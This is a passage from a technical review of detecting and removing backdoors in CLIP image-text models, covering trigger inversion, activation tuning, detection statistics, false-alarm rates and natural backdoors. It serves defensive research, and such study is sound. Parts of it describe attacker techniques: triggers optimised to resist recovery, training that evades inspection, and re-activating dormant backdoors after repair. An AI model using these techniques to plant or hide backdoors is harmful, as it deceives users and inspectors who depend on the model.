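If the recovered and planted triggers act on the same neurons, an inspector can use the recovered trigger to find those neurons and retrain them. InverTune does this in a step called activation tuning, which takes about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

It first looks for the layers that respond most to the trigger. For each layer l, it averages the activations over a batch of clean images x, and again over the same images with the recovered trigger, x'. The relative change is

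$$d_l = \frac{\lVert \bar{a}_l(x') - \bar{a}_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert \bar{a}_l(x)\rVert_2}$$

where $\bar{a}_l$ is the vector of average activations. InverTune selects any layer whose change is more than one standard deviation above the mean over all layers. In the ResNet-50 with a BadCLIP-Dual backdoor, the last of the four stages changed by 1.38 and the others by at most 0.18, so the choice was easy. In a Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16, the change was spread more evenly. The fourth, fifth and sixth of the twelve blocks exceeded the cutoff of 0.29, but none changed by more than 0.35.

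Within the selected layers, InverTune sorts the neurons into two clusters according to how much the trigger changes them, and keeps the cluster with the larger changes. It then trains only these neurons, which form a set C, to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in C}\big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)^2 + \beta\,\big(s(x) - s_{\text{before}}(x)\big)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron i, and s is the similarity between a clean image and its correct text. The first term trains the neurons to respond to a triggered image as they would without the trigger. The second keeps s close to its value before the repair. Sun and colleagues used 200 training steps and a single batch of 64 clean images, although the search for the trigger had used 50,000.

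The second term is essential. With β at 0, the planted trigger's ASR fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy also fell to 0.12%. Neurons that give the same output for every image satisfy the first term perfectly but are useless. A β of 0.5 left an ASR of 0.49% and a clean accuracy of 55.25%. Raising β to 1.75 improved clean accuracy by less than two percentage points and increased the ASR to 10.65%.

The next table shows how often the planted trigger still worked after different repairs. Plain fine-tuning means continuing CLIP's normal training on 500,000 clean pairs. The universal perturbation is the one InverTune computes to identify the target, which Sun and colleagues put in place of the recovered trigger during activation tuning:

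| Attack | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after InverTune (%) | ASR after InverTune (%) | ASR after tuning on universal perturbation (%) | ASR after plain fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.21 | 56.12 | 0.02 | 23.24 | 33.67 |
| Blended | 58.74 | 53.50 | 0.14 | 89.92 | 64.10 |
| SIG | 58.30 | 54.27 | 0.28 | 58.91 | 55.59 |
| WaNet | 58.64 | 54.76 | 0.09 | 25.74 | 58.38 |
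| BadEncoder | 53.10 | 55.84 | 1.02 | 67.13 | 19.71 |
| BadCLIP-Dual | 58.32 | 55.25 | 0.49 | 54.33 | 86.03 |

For BadCLIP-Dual, the strongest of the six attacks, the ASR fell from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy fell by about three points. The Blended model lost more than five points of clean accuracy. The BadEncoder model became more accurate, as it did under plain fine-tuning, probably because further training undid some of the damage from the attack.

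A low ASR only means that the model no longer answers "mushroom" for triggered images. It could still misclassify them as something else. Sun and colleagues plotted the repaired BadCLIP-Dual model's embeddings and report that triggered images returned to their original classes, but they give no accuracy figure for those images.

The repair also works in other settings. The ASR fell to between 1.0% and 1.5% for BadCLIP-Dual backdoors with the targets "banana", "lemon" and "ski". In retrieval on MSCOCO, at most 1.73% of triggered images still retrieved a text about the target in the top ten results. The ASR was also 1% or less with other image encoders, but the two Vision Transformers lost more clean accuracy. ViT-B/16 fell from 66.78% to 59.80% and ViT-B/32 from 60.97% to 54.83%. The three-point loss in Sun and colleagues' summary is for the ResNet-50.

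After one round of search and repair on a model with four BadCLIP-Dual backdoors, three of the triggers still worked on more than 20% of images. A second round reduced the success rate of all four to 2.34% or less, and the total loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 points. An inspector who doesn't know how many backdoors there are would have to repeat the process until the search finds no more triggers.

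### Does the repair need the recovered trigger?

Tuning on the universal perturbation left an average ASR of 53.21%, while Sun and colleagues report 0.13% for the recovered trigger. The 0.13% comes from a table that lists lower rates for SIG and BadEncoder than their main results, which are shown above and average 0.34%. The discrepancy remains in the NDSS version, but it is far too small to affect the comparison.

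The perturbation is a useful control because everything else in the tuning stays the same. It also pushed many images towards "mushroom", but tuning on it barely weakened the backdoor in the Blended model. Evidently a pattern can push images towards the right target and still pick out the wrong neurons, or at least too few of the right ones.

As a closer substitute for the recovered trigger, Sun and colleagues then tuned the BadCLIP-Dual model on adversarial perturbations computed separately for each image and aimed at "mushroom". The planted trigger's ASR fell to 33.42%, compared with 54.33% after tuning on the universal perturbation and 0.49% after tuning on the recovered trigger. Knowing the target therefore helps, but doesn't account for most of the improvement.

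They take this as proof that recovered triggers are a different phenomenon from adversarial examples, which goes further than the experiment supports. The recovered trigger is aimed at the target, uses the same pattern for every image and can change a few pixels completely. No control from outside the inversion search had all three properties. The results do show that the search finds something more useful for repair than ordinary adversarial noise.

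A recovered trigger can help remove a backdoor even if it works less often than the planted one. Sun and colleagues tested InverTune against two attacks in which the attacker knows its loss and settings and optimises the trigger to be harder to recover. The first attack combined this aim with the usual BadCLIP-Dual objective, which hardly helped, as the recovered trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.77%. The second optimised the trigger only to resist recovery and relied on the poisoned fine-tuning to make it effective. The recovered trigger's ASR fell to 63.51%, compared with 99.34% for the planted one, but it was still enough to reduce the planted trigger's ASR to 0.01%.

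In these attacks, the attacker changes the trigger's design. Jindal and colleagues tested an attacker who instead changes the training, teaching the model to respond to the exact trigger and ignore slightly altered copies. This lowered the success rate of CLIP-Inspector's recovered triggers by around 20% on average. Nobody has tried this attack against InverTune, whose repair relies on an approximate copy of the trigger.

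Other repair methods don't use a trigger. Perturb and Recover (PAR), by Singh and colleagues, pushes the embeddings of clean images and texts away from those the backdoored model produces, up to a set distance, while CLIP's normal training loss restores the match between images and captions. The idea is that a large enough change breaks the link between trigger and target, whatever the trigger looks like.

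In Sun and colleagues' tests, PAR was as good as InverTune against Blended, with an ASR of 0.16%, but the ASR remained at 22.94% for SIG and 17.78% for BadCLIP-Dual. It's hard to say how fair the comparison is. In their own tests of PAR against BadCLIP-Dual, Singh and colleagues report a worse result on a ResNet-50, 30.4%, but 18.2% on ViT-B/32, where Sun and colleagues measured 76.37%. The two groups used different targets and amounts of data, and Sun and colleagues changed PAR's learning rates because they couldn't reproduce its results with the original ones.

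Singh and colleagues also show that a repair's success can depend heavily on the test trigger. CleanCLIP, an earlier method that fine-tunes on distorted copies of clean images and captions, reduced the ASR of a random-noise patch to 14.5%. When they replaced the noise with thin coloured stripes, the ASR was 62.3% after CleanCLIP and 42.4% after PAR. Their other triggers included faint triangles and the word "Watermarked" written across the picture. Sun and colleagues didn't test InverTune on any of these. Its search makes no assumptions about stripes or lettering, but it might still fail because the penalty weights matter so much.

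Zhang et al. (2025), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, also repair CLIP without recovering a trigger. They train only 0.27% of its parameters, on a few clean images from the task at hand, and report that the ASR of the most advanced attacks fell from 89.70% to 2.76% on ImageNet. Recovering a trigger is therefore one of several ways to reach a low ASR, but with this method the inspector also learns something about what was wrong with the model.

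### Repairing the prompts instead of the encoder

*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a second repair that begins with inversion, called class-wise prompt tuning. The method keeps both encoders frozen. It first computes noise that imitates the effect of a trigger, then learns a new prompt for each class so that images with this noise still match the right class.

On average, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 85.17% to 0.39%, while clean accuracy hardly changed (58.87% to 58.86%). For BadCLIP-Dual, the ASR fell from 98.81% to 0.54%. These success rates are about as low as InverTune's, but InverTune also lowers accuracy by several points.

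Kong and colleagues' inversion computes separate noise for each image, so it doesn't produce a single trigger that an inspector could look at or test on new pictures. When Sun and colleagues tuned neurons on separate perturbations for each image, a third of attacks still succeeded. This general kind of noise seems to be good enough for adjusting prompts, which is easier than identifying the neurons responsible, perhaps because the prompts only have to move away from the region of the embedding space that triggered images reach.

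Freezing the encoders also limits what the repair covers. The image encoder still gives triggered images almost the same embeddings as before, and only the text side of the comparison has changed. The new prompts protect a classifier with those classes, but not someone who searches the same images with free text or builds the image encoder into a larger model.

### Backdoors that lie dormant after a repair

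Neural Antidote leaves the backdoor in the encoder by design. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that backdoors often also survive repairs that retrain the network. The planted trigger stops working after these repairs, but a slightly altered version of it still activates the backdoor.

They measure what remains with a backdoor existence coefficient. It compares the activations that triggered images produce in three models: the backdoored model A, the repaired model D and a clean model C. For layer l, let $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ be the similarity between the activations of D and A, counting only the neurons most involved in the backdoor. The coefficient is the average over the N layers:

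$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the repaired model still processes triggered images exactly as the backdoored model did, and 0 if it resembles the backdoored model no more than a clean model does. Suppose that in one layer the clean model has a similarity of 0.4 with the backdoored model, and the repaired model has 0.85. That layer contributes (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.75 to the coefficient. In experiments with image classifiers, the coefficient often stayed high after the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. An inspector can't compute the coefficient, because it requires the real trigger and a clean version of the model.

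To wake the backdoor, the attacker starts from the original trigger and searches for a small universal perturbation to add to it. Zhu, Liang and Wu allow each pixel value to change by up to 5% of its range, about three times what CLIP-Inspector permits. They tried this on CLIP models with four different backdoors for "banana", averaging the results:

| Repair | ASR of original trigger after repair (%) | ASR of adjusted trigger (%) |
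|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.84 | 92.08 |
| CleanCLIP | 26.84 | 80.46 |

The attacker doesn't need the repaired model's weights. Perturbations computed on other models that the attacker had repaired worked almost as well, with average success rates of 91.71% and 70.19%.

Neither of these repairs uses trigger inversion, but one repair in the classifier experiments does. Unlearning with a trigger from Neural Cleanse reduced the success rate of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 93.79% to 2.01%. After adjustment, the trigger worked on 96.78% of images.

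Part of this effect is unrelated to the backdoor, because a perturbation of that size can also mislead a clean model. On the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier, it misled a clean model 85.00% of the time, compared with an average of 93.92% for repaired models. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, at 39.76% for the clean model and 71.04% for repaired models. No such comparison exists for CLIP, but one result suggests that ordinary adversarial effects contribute there too, since the adjusted SIG trigger worked on 92.56% of images after fine-tuning, while the original worked on only 77.71% before any repair.

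The study came out before InverTune, and nobody has tested whether a backdoor survives InverTune's repair in this form. Less of the backdoor may remain, because activation tuning directly changes the internal response to the trigger, and Zhu, Liang and Wu expect their attack to be harder against such a repair. But InverTune tunes on an approximate trigger. Sun and colleagues found that the universal perturbation they had computed for the backdoored model no longer worked on the repaired one, but an attacker would compute a new perturbation for the repaired model, starting from the original trigger.

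## Does a trigger that works prove that a backdoor was planted?

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew what to look for. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model has only the recovered trigger and its attack success rate (ASR). Even a very high ASR is weak evidence by itself, because a search with enough freedom also finds a working pattern in a clean model.

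### Neural Cleanse succeeds on a clean model

Jindal and colleagues tested this on CLIP. They prompt-tuned a ViT-B/16 model on each of ten datasets, ranging from everyday objects to aircraft and satellite images, and made five versions for each dataset. One version was clean, and the other four each had a different backdoor (BadCLIP-Prompt, Blended, WaNet or SIBA). SIBA's trigger is sparse and faint, changing 1,600 pixels, about 3% of the image, by at most 8/255.

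On each of the 50 models, they ran CLIP-Inspector and adapted versions of Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor. All three methods used the same 1,000 unrelated images and searched for a trigger for each of up to 50 candidate classes, including the attacker's target. The table shows the results for the five models trained on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Except in the last column, the figures are for the class that the attacks target:

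| Model | Neural Cleanse ASR (%) | Neural Cleanse mask norm | Pixel Backdoor ASR (%) | CLIP-Inspector ASR (%) | CLIP-Inspector, highest ASR of any other class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.64 | 9,875 | 85.77 | 7.51 | 33.90 |
| BadCLIP-Prompt | 99.49 | 3,836 | 88.64 | 94.74 | 28.47 |
| Blended | 99.34 | 575 | 97.08 | 99.02 | 26.34 |
| SIBA | 99.52 | 2,861 | 91.18 | 92.69 | 26.94 |
| WaNet | 99.48 | 4,896 | 87.08 | 73.33 | 22.72 |

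Neural Cleanse's trigger worked slightly more often on the clean model than on any of the backdoored ones. Because the method adjusts its penalty to reach a high success rate, that rate can't show whether a backdoor was planted, and a model has to be judged by the size of the mask.

The clean model needed a mask at least twice as large as any of the backdoored models did. But Neural Cleanse compares each class only with the other classes of the same model, and on Caltech101 this comparison caught just one of the four backdoors. An inspector who also had the clean model's mask norm could have distinguished all four backdoored models from the clean one, though a single clean model isn't enough to establish how much this norm normally varies.

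### Why a tight limit separates the cases

CLIP-Inspector's search is much more constrained, as it limits pixel changes to 4/255 and runs for only about 32 steps. On the clean Caltech101 model, the trigger it found for the target class worked on 7.51% of images, compared with 73% to 99% on the backdoored models.

The likely reason is that small changes can also mislead a clean model, but different images need different changes, so it is hard to find one pattern within such a narrow range that works on nearly all of them. Backdoor training makes the model respond strongly to one pattern, whatever else is in the picture. The gradients from different images then point in largely similar directions, so even a short search makes rapid progress.

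CLIP-Inspector's anomaly score rewards both success and speed. For each class c, it is

$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

where each z is the number of standard deviations by which the class differs from the average of all candidate classes. The loss is averaged over the whole search, so a class whose loss drops in the first few steps gets a better score than one that gets there slowly. For the target class on Caltech101, this average was 5.2 in the clean model and between −4.6 and −11.2 in the backdoored ones. A negative loss means that the target outscored its strongest rival on average.

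The gap between clean and backdoored models is smaller than the 7.51% suggests. In the same clean model, CLIP-Inspector found a trigger for another class that worked on 33.90% of images. An inspector doesn't know which class to check, so the fair comparison is between 33.90% and 73.33%, the weakest result from a backdoored model.

### Results on all 50 models

To reach a verdict, CLIP-Inspector standardises the scores S(c) once more and flags the model if any class is at least 2 standard deviations above the mean. The table counts the classes that each method flagged and gives its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing:

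| Method | AUC | Target classes found (of 40) | Other classes flagged in backdoored models | Classes flagged in clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 121 | 19 |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 45 | 10 |
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 2 | 1 |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. But none of the four attacks uses a compact patch, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse was built to find, so we can infer little from this result about how well it would do against a BadNets backdoor in CLIP.

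CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of the 50 models. It flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and one of the ten clean ones. Its 94% accuracy is less impressive given that calling every model backdoored would have scored 80%. For one of the 38, a satellite-image model with a WaNet backdoor, it identified the wrong target class.

All three wrong verdicts came from datasets on which CLIP does poorly. The clean model that the method wrongly flagged identifies aircraft types, and had only 37% accuracy on the classes it had been tuned for. The two missed backdoors were in models for textures and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the method works less well when the classes are hard to tell apart. The satellite dataset also has only ten classes, and the highest of ten standardised scores cannot exceed 3, which is only slightly above the cutoff of 2.

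With 50 classes, the same cutoff of 2 is very low. If the scores of harmless classes followed a normal distribution, the highest of the 50 would exceed it in about two thirds of clean models. Only one clean model in ten was flagged, perhaps because another rule was also applied. In a comment on one model, Jindal and colleagues treat the anomaly score as invalid if the trigger works on less than half of the images. A rule like this would not have flagged the Caltech101 model, where no class's trigger worked on more than 34% of images.

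### Backdoors in the image encoder

Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, so these results might not carry over to the fine-tuned encoders of the previous section. Jindal and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three CLIP models completely, planting a different trigger in each image encoder, and ran CLIP-Inspector with the same settings:

| Planted pattern | ASR of planted trigger (%) | ASR of recovered trigger (%) | Anomaly score |
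|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.7 | 98.75 | 6.15 |
| Triangle | 86.1 | 96.88 | 5.93 |
| Written text | 94.7 | 62.4 | 4.38 |

CLIP-Inspector identified the target in all three cases. The recovered trigger for the triangle worked more often than the triangle itself, so it can't be just an imperfect copy. It may activate the backdoor more strongly, or it may also use weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. The written text was harder to imitate with faint changes to the whole image.

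Jindal and colleagues report that the method also distinguished these three backdoored encoders from clean ones. However, three is too few to estimate a detection rate, and they published no scores for clean encoders.

### What the repair controls show

Jindal and colleagues also used the recovered triggers to repair the prompt-tuned models. They added the trigger to a small set of labelled images, kept the correct labels and continued prompt tuning for a few steps. They compared this with three controls, in which they tuned on the same kind of images without a trigger, with random noise, or with a trigger that CLIP-Inspector had recovered for the wrong class. The table shows the ASR (%) of the attacker's own trigger, averaged over the ten datasets:

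| Attack | Before repair | No trigger | Random noise | Wrong-class trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP-Prompt | 99.0 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| BadCLIP-Prompt, adaptive | 64.1 | 59.4 | 55.1 | 43.5 | 4.2 |
| Blended | 99.7 | 87.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 7.6 |
| SIBA | 66.3 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| WaNet | 92.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 | 70.0 | 5.3 |
| Average | 84.4 | 64.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 6.1 |

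The adaptive version of the attack is designed to make recovery harder. Clean accuracy was 80.6% before tuning on the recovered trigger and 80.8% after.

The SIBA row shows why a drop in ASR is not good evidence without controls. Training with the recovered trigger lowered the ASR from 66.3% to 5.8%, but training on clean images alone lowered it to 8.3%, because the SIBA backdoor was so fragile that almost any further training removed it. For the other attacks, only the recovered trigger brought the ASR below 40%.

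The wrong-class trigger is the most informative control because it comes from the same search on the same model with the same pixel limit. Its failure shows that not every pattern optimised against the model works. But triggers for other classes usually worked on only about 5% of images, so they gave the model much less to unlearn. They also sent those images to a class other than the attacker's target. A closer control would be a pattern that sends most images to the attacker's target without using the backdoor.

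Much of a repair's success may come from knowing the target. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that when the target class is known, unlearning with randomly generated images as triggers is enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%. The result was similar in InverTune's control on CLIP, where about a third of attacks still succeeded after Sun and colleagues tuned on adversarial perturbations aimed at the right target. In both cases, a fall from 95% to 30% is weak evidence that the search found the backdoor, but a fall to 6% is harder to explain if it didn't.

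A failed repair doesn't show that the trigger missed the backdoor, either. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied image classifiers in which many different patterns activate the same backdoor. They point out that a pattern can make a model label a cat as a dog by activating a backdoor, or simply by using what the model has learned about dogs. To tell the two apart, they measure the average direction in which the planted trigger moves the model's internal features:

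$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of images with and without the trigger. When clean features in a CIFAR-10 classifier were moved along d by as much as the real trigger shifted them, the target's probability rose from about 7% to nearly 100%.

Abad and colleagues then built new patterns that reached the target by moving along d. Training the model to ignore these patterns mostly failed to remove the backdoor, even though the patterns were designed to use it. An inspector can't use this test to confirm a finding in a model of unknown origin, because computing d requires the planted trigger. The repair controls also require the trigger, because they measure how often it still works. Both can still show in the laboratory that a search method finds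 real backdoors.

### How many alarms would be true?

CLIP-Inspector caught 95% of the backdoored models and flagged 10% of the clean ones. What an alarm means also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1% of the models sent for inspection have one. Out of 10,000 models, the method would correctly flag 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is then

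$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.09$$

so about 91% of alarms would be false. An alarm is still useful, since it raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 9%, but it is a reason to look more closely and not a verdict.

This problem is hard to see in the test collection because four fifths of its models have backdoors, so 38 of the 39 alarms were true. It is less hidden in competitions, where a smaller share of the models have backdoors. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), a round of the TrojAI programme might mix 500 clean models with 500 backdoored ones. At CLIP-Inspector's rates, about 90% of alarms in such a round would be true.

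The 1% share of backdoored models is an assumption, and the false alarm rate is almost as uncertain. One false alarm among ten clean models gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the true rate. If 1% of models are backdoored, the share of alarms that are true could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 79%. Even with no false alarms among ten clean models, the rate would still be uncertain. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, a method would have to be tested on about 300 clean models without raising a false alarm.

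Making a clean CLIP model by prompt tuning takes much less compute than pretraining one, so a test of this size seems feasible for prompt-tuned models. There may not be enough independently trained general-purpose encoders to run the test on them.

### Working triggers in models nobody poisoned

Clean CLIP models also have strong triggers outside CLIP-Inspector's narrow limits. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal adversarial perturbations by maximising the similarity between the perturbed images and a chosen text, averaged over many CLIP encoders, with a pixel limit of 12/255. At each step, the search used the encoders that the perturbation was worst at fooling.

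They then tried the patterns on nine other CLIP encoders, including five released by OpenAI, which had played no part in the search. For zero-shot classification, they added the target text to the list of classes. The table gives the ASR (%), averaged over the nine encoders and ten target texts:

| Encoders available to the search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | Average over eight datasets |
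|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.9 | 50.1 | 44.2 | 75.8 |
| 32 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 54.4 | 79.7 |
| 64 | 100.0 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 80.4 |

Nobody is known to have planted backdoors in these nine encoders, and it is unlikely that they all have backdoors for the same ten texts. Yet one pattern made models it was not optimised for match more than half of ImageNet's images to a text chosen in advance. An inspector who found such a pattern in a single model could easily mistake it for a planted trigger. Huang and colleagues say that a targeted universal perturbation can be seen as a kind of backdoor trigger that needs no poisoning.

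These results don't contradict CLIP-Inspector's low success rate on a clean model, because they used a pixel limit three times as high and many more steps. One pass through ImageNet in batches of 1,024 takes about 1,250 steps, compared with CLIP-Inspector's 32.

A perturbation optimised without a target class can also favour one class in a clean model. When Huang and colleagues applied one to OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the model classified 18.0% of ImageNet images as "jay" and 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images as "ray". InverTune identifies a backdoor's target by looking for a rise in the share of images assigned to one class, and for BadEncoder that rise was only 4.2 points. The two perturbations came from different searches, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a large rise for one class doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

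Searches with a mask and pattern have the same problem. In the same work, Huang and colleagues optimised a patch only to cause errors, using the L1 and total-variation penalties common in trigger inversion. A patch optimised on 16 encoders removed 48.1% of the other encoders' ImageNet accuracy, and one optimised on 64 removed 99.9%. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of encoders, but the 64-encoder search also used a size penalty only a third as strong, which allows a larger patch.

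A working patch in a clean model can be small, too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a VGG16 classifier downloaded from the official PyTorch website. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, about 22 × 22 pixels, and made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The planted trigger in the paper's example of a poisoned ImageNet model covered 4.6% of the image.

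Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models for images and text, with at least one in every model. Some worked on any input and others only on inputs from one class. They trace these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. By their definition, an accurate model has a backdoor if one fixed change makes it misclassify most inputs without changing what a person sees, regardless of how the model came to respond this way. A recovered trigger that works therefore proves, by this definition, that the model has a backdoor, but not that anyone planted it.

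Whether a trigger was planted or comes from a natural weakness matters a great deal to someone who accuses a supplier of sabotage, but it may not matter much to a customer deciding whether to use the model, since an attacker can exploit either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* concludes that natural weaknesses make it hard to distinguish a flawed model from one that somebody attacked.

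### What to compare a recovered trigger with

To show that a recovered trigger was planted, investigators need clean reference models. The quickest check is to apply the recovered pattern to those models. If it also works on them, it probably exploits a weakness that the models share. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because a universal perturbation may also fail to transfer. *BackWeak* (2025) notes only that such perturbations often remain effective on other models.

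Repeating the whole search on the clean models is more informative, because it shows whether the method would have found an equally effective trigger without a backdoor. Sun and colleagues did this with InverTune on one clean CLIP.

The reference models should resemble the suspect in everything except the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example from a method that looks for backdoors in the weights of language models. Two clean models scored 5% and 6% above the detection threshold because their developers had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the typical size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six clean models in that test and still detected every backdoored one. A public CLIP model with an unusual training set may have no close match, in which case several imperfect references are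 better than one.

The inspector should also search for other targets in the suspect model. If triggers for a dozen unrelated texts work equally well, the one under suspicion isn't special. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detection method for language models, turns this comparison into a p-value. It uses the scores of the other K − 1 classes to estimate a distribution G of harmless scores, and computes

$$p = 1 - G(\mu)^{K-1}$$

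where μ is the highest score. The exponent corrects for the number of classes, since the highest of many harmless scores is bound to be fairly high. With 50 classes and normally distributed scores, a score 2 standard deviations above the mean gives p = 0.68, which is no evidence at all. A p-value below 0.05 requires about 3.1 standard deviations.

Comparing targets within the suspect model can't replace comparing it with a clean model, because some classes are easy to reach without any backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) warns that classes with naturally strong or unusual features can stand out in a clean model and cause false alarms. The best comparison for a "banana" trigger in a suspect model is therefore a "banana" trigger in a clean one, along with triggers for other targets in both.

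All these searches need to use the same images, pixel limit or mask penalty, number of steps and number of random starts. In Abad and colleagues' tests on a Tiny ImageNet classifier with a BadNets backdoor, ordinary adversarial perturbations aimed at the target succeeded 34% of the time with a pixel limit of 8/255 and 93% with 32/255. The searches also need the same number of attempts, including failed ones. If an inspector tries twenty penalty weights on the suspect model and keeps the best trigger, each reference model should get twenty attempts too.

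## What was recovered from a publicly released OpenCLIP model?

OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP whose developers also publish trained models. In one of these, a ResNet-50 trained on about 12 million web images, Huang and colleagues report finding a backdoor that nobody planted. They recovered a pattern that makes the model match nearly every ImageNet photograph to the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

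The paper calls this pattern an unintentional backdoor, meaning the model learned it from images and captions that happened to be repeated in its training data. The pattern certainly works as a trigger, but it's much less clear that the repeated data caused it.

### How an outlier detector found the cakes

The case began with a dataset. Huang and colleagues wanted a way to find poisoned image-text pairs among millions of harmless ones. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data, embed the images with it, and check how isolated each image is. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k set to 16. Their preferred score compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

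$$\text{DAO}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the k nearest neighbours of q, and LID(o) estimates how fast the number of images grows with distance from neighbour o. An image scores about 1 if its surroundings are as crowded as its neighbours'. If its distance is twice theirs and LID is 3, it scores 2³ = 8.

A picture with hundreds of near copies can still count as isolated because the detector looks for neighbours only within a random batch of images. If 0.03% of the images in the dataset show the same cake, a batch of 2,000 contains fewer than one of them on average, so a cake's 16 nearest neighbours are nearly all pictures of something else. Images with a planted trigger stand out in the same way, as long as they are rare. The method takes under 15 minutes for a dataset of a few million images on four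 data-centre graphics cards.

Huang and colleagues then ran the detector on the original version of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), without adding any poison. The images it flagged included similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption quoted above. These pictures appear 798 times, about 0.03% of the dataset.

The detector also flagged many images unrelated to backdoors, so a high score shows only that an image is unusual. According to the project's documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, many of these were placeholders that websites serve when the original picture is no longer available, still paired with the original caption. Unlike the placeholders, which have many different captions, the cake images all have the same one, so a model could learn to link the cakes to that caption.

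The suspicion is reasonable because the dataset contains more than 600 copies of the cake image, and Carlini and Terzis needed to add only 300 poisoned pairs to it to create a backdoor that worked half the time.

The captions in Carlini and Terzis's poisoned pairs were wrong, however, whereas the cake caption fairly describes the cake pictures. A model that matches the pictures to that caption has learned something correct. It has a backdoor only if a small part of such a picture can override whatever else an image shows.

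### From the caption to a trigger

To test this, Huang and colleagues ran the mask-and-pattern search described earlier, which maximises similarity to a single text and does not include rival texts. They used 250 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.05, and penalty weights of 0.0001 for mask size and 70 for total variation. The mask started at 1 everywhere, and the pattern started as a birthday-cake image.

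With a mask of 1, the pattern replaces the entire input, so at the first step every photograph in the search becomes the same picture of a cake, which presumably already matches the caption very well. The search then has to remove as much of the cake as possible without losing the match. Most inversion searches instead start from noise or a grey image and have to find a pattern that works.

The size penalty should still prevent the search from keeping the whole cake. If the penalty adds up all the mask values, as in Neural Cleanse, the penalty for a full mask on a 224 × 224 pixel image is 50,176 × 0.0001 = 5.0. If the best trigger raises the similarity to the caption by 0.3, any mask with a norm above 3,000, or about 6% of the image, would give a worse total than no mask. A search that converged well would therefore end with a fairly small trigger.

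Huang and colleagues did this for two models, their own CLIP trained on CC3M and the OpenCLIP model. As a control, they ran the search twice for a target unrelated to the cakes, "a photo of great white shark":

| Target | Starting pattern | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cake caption, CC3M model | Birthday-cake image | 92.38 |
| Cake caption, OpenCLIP model | Birthday-cake image | 98.92 |
| Great white shark, first run | Random values | 45.37 |
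| Great white shark, second run | Random values | 13.09 |

The search found a working cake trigger in two models that different people had trained on different datasets. Even the better shark run succeeded less than half as often as the weaker cake run, so these settings evidently don't produce a near-perfect trigger for every text from every starting point.

### How they counted a success

Ecosyste.ms' copy of the documentation describes a script that puts the trigger on every image in ImageNet's validation set and runs zero-shot classification. ImageNet has no class for the cake caption, so the script adds the caption as an extra class. An attack succeeds if the caption scores higher than all 1,000 ordinary classes. The documentation gives an expected success rate of 98.8%, close to the paper's 98.92%.

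This is a demanding test in some ways, since random guessing would succeed only about 0.1% of the time.

But the extra class, birthday cake, has fewer similar classes to compete with than great white shark does. ImageNet has a class for candles but none for birthday cakes, so a pattern that looks vaguely like a cake has few other classes to match. Great white shark competes with tiger shark and hammerhead. The search doesn't optimise against competing classes, so a pattern that looks vaguely like a shark could raise the scores of all three and leave one of the other two highest.

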